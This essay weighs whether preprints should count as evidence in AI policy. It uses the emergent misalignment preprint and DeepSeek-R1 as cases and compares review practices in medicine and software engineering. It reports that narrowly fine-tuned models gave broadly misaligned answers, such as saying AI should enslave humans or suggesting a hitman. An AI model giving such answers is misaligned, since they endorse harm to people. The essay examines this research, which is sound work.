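People who must decide before peer review is finished have to choose between unreviewed evidence and none. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on advanced AI. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

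Two preprints from early 2025 that later led to articles in *Nature* show what waiting for peer review would have meant. The first, posted in February, described an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Afterwards the model also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers contrary to human values, on subjects unrelated to code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

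The original paper passed review at ICML, which met in July 2025, so a reviewed version was available about five months after the preprint. A sequel, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* eleven months after the preprint. The journal received the manuscript on 18 April 2025, accepted it seven months later and put it online on 14 January 2026.

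In the *Nature* version, Betley and colleagues added experiments that track the bad behaviour during training. These suggest that stopping the training early would not prevent it. They also found the effect in a "base" model, which has not yet been trained to be a helpful and safe chatbot, so the later chatbot training can't be the sole cause. A supplementary note defends the word "emergent", perhaps because a reviewer had questioned it. The researchers may have planned much of this anyway, so not all of it can be credited to peer review. None of the additions overturned the original finding.

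Companies often fine-tune models for narrow tasks, and a company about to release such a model in March 2025 had good reason to test it for this problem at once. Other researchers posted at least four follow-up preprints in June, the month before ICML met, and by the time *Nature* published, Betley and colleagues could cite a small literature on causes and remedies. Anyone who relied on journals would have learned of the problem much later. The OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is dated 14 January 2026 and cites the *Nature* article.

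The second preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared in January. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained a model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers, and let anyone download it. US share prices fell sharply. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version eight months later, on 17 September.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to reviewers by toning down language that made the model sound human and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. For the first time, the team also disclosed the cost of training R1, in a new supplement. It was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model R1 was built on. People at OpenAI reportedly suspected that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not, but acknowledged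 that the underlying model's training data included web pages containing AI-generated text.

These details are useful, but they came too late for many of the people who needed them. Investors reacted to news of a cheap rival in January, eight months before they could read what R1 itself had cost to train. By September, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times and had already decided whether to trust it.

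Early release also helped the review. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's output, but he was fairly confident because other laboratories' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method suggested that it worked without that output. He would not have had this evidence if everyone had waited for the reviewed paper.

Arguments about R1 continued after peer review. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that another reviewer, at Arizona State University, thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, describes a later critique that questioned the R1 paper's claims about innovation and cost, and its peer review.

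Critics object that preprints can attract publicity before they have been reviewed. The MIT preprint on AI and materials discovery received months of admiring coverage before the university disowned it, and corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original story. This is a serious problem, but a careful reader can't prevent it by ignoring preprints, since journalists and investors will read them anyway.

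A better safeguard is to match the action to the strength of the evidence. Testing a fine-tuned model for misalignment takes little effort, so the company loses little if the preprint turns out to be wrong. Banning fine-tuning because of the same preprint would have been disruptive and hard to reverse. People who don't need an answer quickly, such as textbook writers, can usually wait for the reviewed version.

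### Some results exist only inside companies

In one follow-up to the emergent misalignment preprint, OpenAI researchers found that the effect was stronger in a "helpful-only" version of their o3-mini model, which did not receive the usual safety training, than in models that did. Companies do not normally release such versions, so outsiders could not have run this experiment. A reader who excluded all unreviewed company research in the summer of 2025 would have missed this result.

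The obvious objection is that companies have a conflict of interest, because they choose what to publish and have products to protect. Experience with other industries supports this concern. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites research finding that, in comments to the US Food and Drug Administration about tobacco, opponents of regulation relied more than supporters did on sources that had not been peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest.

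In the same study's figures for AI, businesses cited their own research 117 times in comments to regulators, and 75 of those citations (64.1%) were to preprints. For universities the share was 38.5%. The researchers treat this difference as a pattern to explore, because the business figure comes from a small number of citations. Self-citations made up 15.6% of the research that businesses cited, compared with 40.3% for universities.

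Peer review offers limited protection against conflicts of interest. A company can choose which papers to submit to a journal, just as it chooses which to post on its website, and reviewers never see the ones it holds back. Readers therefore have reason to check who funded and wrote a study, whether or not it was peer-reviewed.

### Null results

Null results rarely reach journals, so a reader who skips preprints, workshops and forums misses much of what researchers write about them. In the preprint *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule during one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a version of the model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong example, which is useful to know for anyone who hopes to fix emergent misalignment by adjusting the schedule.

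But a null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Perhaps no better schedule exists, or perhaps Zhang and colleagues didn't try the right one. Careless experiments also tend to find nothing, so many unreviewed null results may be due to mistakes. A good reviewer would ask whether the method could have detected a real effect.

Readers can ask that too. They can look for a positive control, which is a test on a case where the effect is known to exist. If the method fails there, its null results elsewhere mean little. Checking every forum post this way takes time, though, and doesn't reveal the experiments that nobody wrote up.

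### Free access

Preprints are free to read, while some journals require a subscription. *Honest Brokers* suggests this is one reason people who write to regulators cite so many preprints. A small charity or city government may be able to read a paper only as a preprint.

Free access is a good reason to post papers on a free repository, but not to rely on unreviewed ones, because authors can post a paper after it has passed review. The argument for relying on unreviewed papers is especially weak in AI, where the proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are free, as are JMLR and TMLR. Even the *Nature* article on emergent misalignment is open access. Free access matters more for research on AI's effects in law, medicine or the labour market, where more journals charge readers. Readers who find a free preprint in those fields should at least check the abstract of the published version to see whether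 the conclusion has changed.

### Review filters papers weakly

If two NeurIPS committees disagree about a quarter of the papers they both review, and reviewers miss many errors, excluding unreviewed papers may throw away good evidence for little gain in quality. Defenders of exclusion can reply that a weak filter is better than none, since nobody can check every new preprint on arXiv.

Both sides have a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of 1,000 submitted papers are sound, and reviewers accept 35% of the sound papers and 15% of the unsound ones.

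| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 175 | 75 | 70% |
| Rejected | 325 | 425 | 43% |

Someone with time for only 50 papers should start with the accepted ones, which are much more likely to be sound. But ignoring the rejected papers altogether means missing 325 of the 500 sound ones. Peer review is therefore a reasonable way to decide what to read first when a subject has thousands of papers, but the lack of it is a poor reason to rule out a paper when the subject has only five, as is common for new safety problems.

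The last objection concerns public trust. If a government cites a preprint that later proves wrong, opponents can use the failure to dismiss everything else the government has published about AI. Journalists and members of the public may also not know that "a study found" can refer to a paper that no reviewer has read. It is hard to say how much a failed preprint reduces trust, and reviewed papers sometimes prove wrong too. Still, the worry is reasonable, and writing "an unreviewed preprint found" instead takes almost no effort and warns readers from the start.

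### What reaches US regulators

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers* (November 2026) shows how much of the research in these comments is unreviewed. It covers 40 of 208 possible proceedings on AI, those that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. Removing short comments, duplicates and unusable files left 2,664 comments.

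A language model then extracted the citations. About 80% of its output matched the human labels, so the 41.9% share of preprints among research citations is approximate. The researchers compare this share with an earlier finding that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

All kinds of commenters cited preprints. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers allowed for comment length and for organisations that commented several times.

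Commenters cited 401 preprints that later passed peer review. A rule allowing them to cite only reviewed papers would have excluded all 401 at the time they were needed.

Some of the other 520 may still be under review, and others may have been unlucky with reviewers, never submitted, or published under a new title, so they are not necessarily failures. If the whole sample reached the 66% to 77% publication rate of older computer science preprints, another 200 to 300 of the 520 would be published.

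The study did not examine what each citation was for, so a commenter may have cited a preprint as decisive proof or only in passing. It also could not measure whether the evidence changed any agency's decision, because many of the proceedings have not led to a rule.

### The source rules of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a good example of a body with a reputation to protect using unreviewed work, as it cites preprints and company system cards freely. The 2026 edition appeared on 3 February and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to the think tank BISI's briefing, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, and they could hardly have been so current if they had used only reviewed papers.

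An asterisk in the reference list shows that a for-profit AI company published the work, or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Of the first 40 references, which mostly document examples of AI systems, 31 have an asterisk. We can't generalize from that share to the other 1,400 references, but it shows how hard it would be even to describe current systems without company sources.

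The asterisk marks possible conflicts of interest, regardless of peer review. The R1 article would get one even in its *Nature* version, while the emergent misalignment preprint would not, because its authors worked mainly at universities and non-profit organisations. The rule is simple to apply, but it misses some conflicts. A paper with four company employees among ten authors gets no asterisk unless a company published it, and work by company-funded academics gets none either.

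An earlier edition explained how to choose sources. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, said that not all sources were peer-reviewed because the field was moving quickly, but that the report would cite only high-quality ones. It listed six signs of quality. A source should:

- make an original contribution that advances the field
- engage thoroughly with earlier research and interpret it accurately
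- discuss possible objections in good faith
- describe its methods clearly and discuss why it chose them
- make its limitations clear
- have influenced the scientific community

These questions are sensible, but a reader can answer the first five largely from the text, which a dishonest author can make convincing. The MIT preprint could probably have met most of the six criteria before its data came under suspicion. None of the criteria covers whether data and code are available or whether anyone has repeated the work. The last criterion also conflicts with the argument from speed, since a preprint posted last week has had no time to influence anyone.

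The report itself was also peer-reviewed. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the combined version went to a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. This review should catch a claim that most experts would dispute, but the reviewers are unlikely to have checked the data behind each source.

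### What medicine and software engineering advise

Medical researchers faced this question long before AI researchers did. Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, tells its reviewers to search grey literature and to include studies whatever their publication status, unless they can justify leaving them out. Its main reason is publication bias, which tends to make treatments look better than they are. The reviewers then judge each study's risk of bias by how it was done, for instance how the researchers assigned patients to treatments.

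AI safety researchers can copy medicine's practice of treating finding a study and judging it as separate steps. The search is harder to copy, because doctors can look up trials in public registers even if the results are unpublished. AI safety has no comparable list of experiments that have been started.

Software engineering is closer to AI, since much of its knowledge comes from people in industry who have little reason to write journal articles. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (2019), by Garousi and colleagues, explains how to include sources such as blog posts, videos and white papers in a systematic review. A review that combines these with journal and conference papers is called "multivocal". The type of outlet is only one of several criteria in the guidelines' quality checklist. Others include who produced the source, how they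 worked, whether they seem objective and when they wrote it.

Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen, in *How Should Software Engineering Secondary Studies Include Grey Material?*, consider whether reviewers need new rules for evidence that has not been peer-reviewed. They point out that the purpose of a systematic review already limits what it can use, partly because other researchers have to be able to audit it. Blog posts make auditing difficult because their authors can edit or delete them. ArXiv keeps every version of a preprint, so preprints there don't have this problem. Anyone who cites a system card or a forum post should save a dated copy.

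Software engineers who use grey literature seem to be cautious about it. *On using grey literature and google scholar in systematic literature reviews* (2020) found that 67.7% of the grey sources in their systematic reviews came from universities, research institutes, laboratories and scientific societies. Google Scholar could find 96% of the studies the reviews used, and most of those it missed were grey. A reviewer who wants company reports or forum posts therefore has to search for them separately.

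### Grading one preprint

In practice, all this guidance means judging papers one at a time. The emergent misalignment preprint is a good example because it made a surprising claim, and later work shows how well the claim held up. The order below puts publication type last so that readers don't judge a paper by it before looking at the evidence.

| Criterion | What the paper offers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
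| Data and code | Both are on GitHub, but GPT-4o itself is private | Good |
| Comparison conditions | Three sets of control models | Very good |
| Sample size | 6,000 training examples, but only eight main test questions | Mixed |
| Independent replication | None at first, several groups from June 2025 | None, then strong |
| Authors' interests | None declared; some authors work at organisations that study AI risk | Slight concern |
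| Publication type | Preprint, then a conference paper, with a sequel in *Nature* | Adds a little |

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o, and OpenAI may withdraw it. But Betley and colleagues also ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. Readers can therefore repeat the Qwen experiment exactly and follow instructions for the GPT-4o one.

The controls are the best part of the design. One group of models was trained on secure code, to test whether fine-tuning on code was enough to cause the problem. Another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because the code was identical, which suggests that the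 misalignment depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

The sample of eight questions is a bigger weakness than it looks. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. In some experiments they collected 1,000 answers per question, which makes the rate for each question precise, but thousands of answers don't help if the eight questions are unusual. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The 20% figure is not the chance that such a model will misbehave in ordinary use, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm.

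The most important doubt was whether the effect was real, and replication has since answered it. Turner and colleagues, none of whom had worked on the original paper, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. They saw the effect in three model families, including in some very small models. The OpenAI study is also good evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own models. Two other follow-ups are less independent, because their authors include Betley and Owain Evans, who supervised the *Nature* article.

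The authors' interests are a minor worry. They declared no competing interests, but they had a grant from Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of safety research, and free computing credits from OpenAI. Researchers who study AI risk may also gain attention from an alarming result. These interests would matter more if the data were secret or nobody else had found the same thing.

When it first appeared, the preprint was strong enough evidence to justify a quick test of any fine-tuned model and an attempt to replicate the result, but not yet a claim about how models in general behave. By the end of June 2025, after the first replications, readers could be confident that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. ICML published the paper a few weeks later, which added little to what they already knew.

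The R1 article would do worse on the first criterion, even though it passed peer review at *Nature*. Anyone can download the model, but DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can check directly what R1 learned from. A ranking by publication type alone would have put the R1 article above the emergent misalignment preprint.

### Which criteria have evidence behind them?

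No study seems to have tested whether AI papers that score well on a list like this are more likely to hold up. The support for the individual criteria varies.

In machine learning, the most direct evidence supports checking the conditions under which methods were compared. In the study of fluid equations described earlier, 79% of the claims to beat traditional methods relied on a weak comparison, so a reader who had checked only the comparison would have questioned most of them.

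If a model misbehaves in 20% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases will usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of that rate, while a sample of 50 can easily be off by 11. These margins assume that the cases are a random sample of the situations that matter, so they do not apply to eight selected questions.

The case for data and code is good but rests on fewer examples. Sharing code makes errors easier to find if someone checks it. The flaw in the machine-written workshop paper, for example, was visible in the code but not in the text. In computer science, preprints that were later published had code available more often than those that were not, but that may only mean that careful authors both share code and get published.

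Evidence on how authors' interests affect their conclusions comes mostly from outside AI. A Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. AI companies probably face similar temptations, but nobody appears to have measured the effect in safety research.

Independent replication needs less of this kind of support because it tests the claim itself. It can still mislead if the second team uses the same flawed test or publishes only when the replication succeeds. Several of the studies of emergent misalignment use a language model to judge the answers, so a flaw in that method could affect them all.

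Publication type has been studied more than the other criteria for judging a paper, and its measured benefit is small. It is enough to favor the peer-reviewed paper when two papers are otherwise equally convincing. A sensitivity analysis will show whether a literature review's conclusion depends on how much weight unreviewed papers get.
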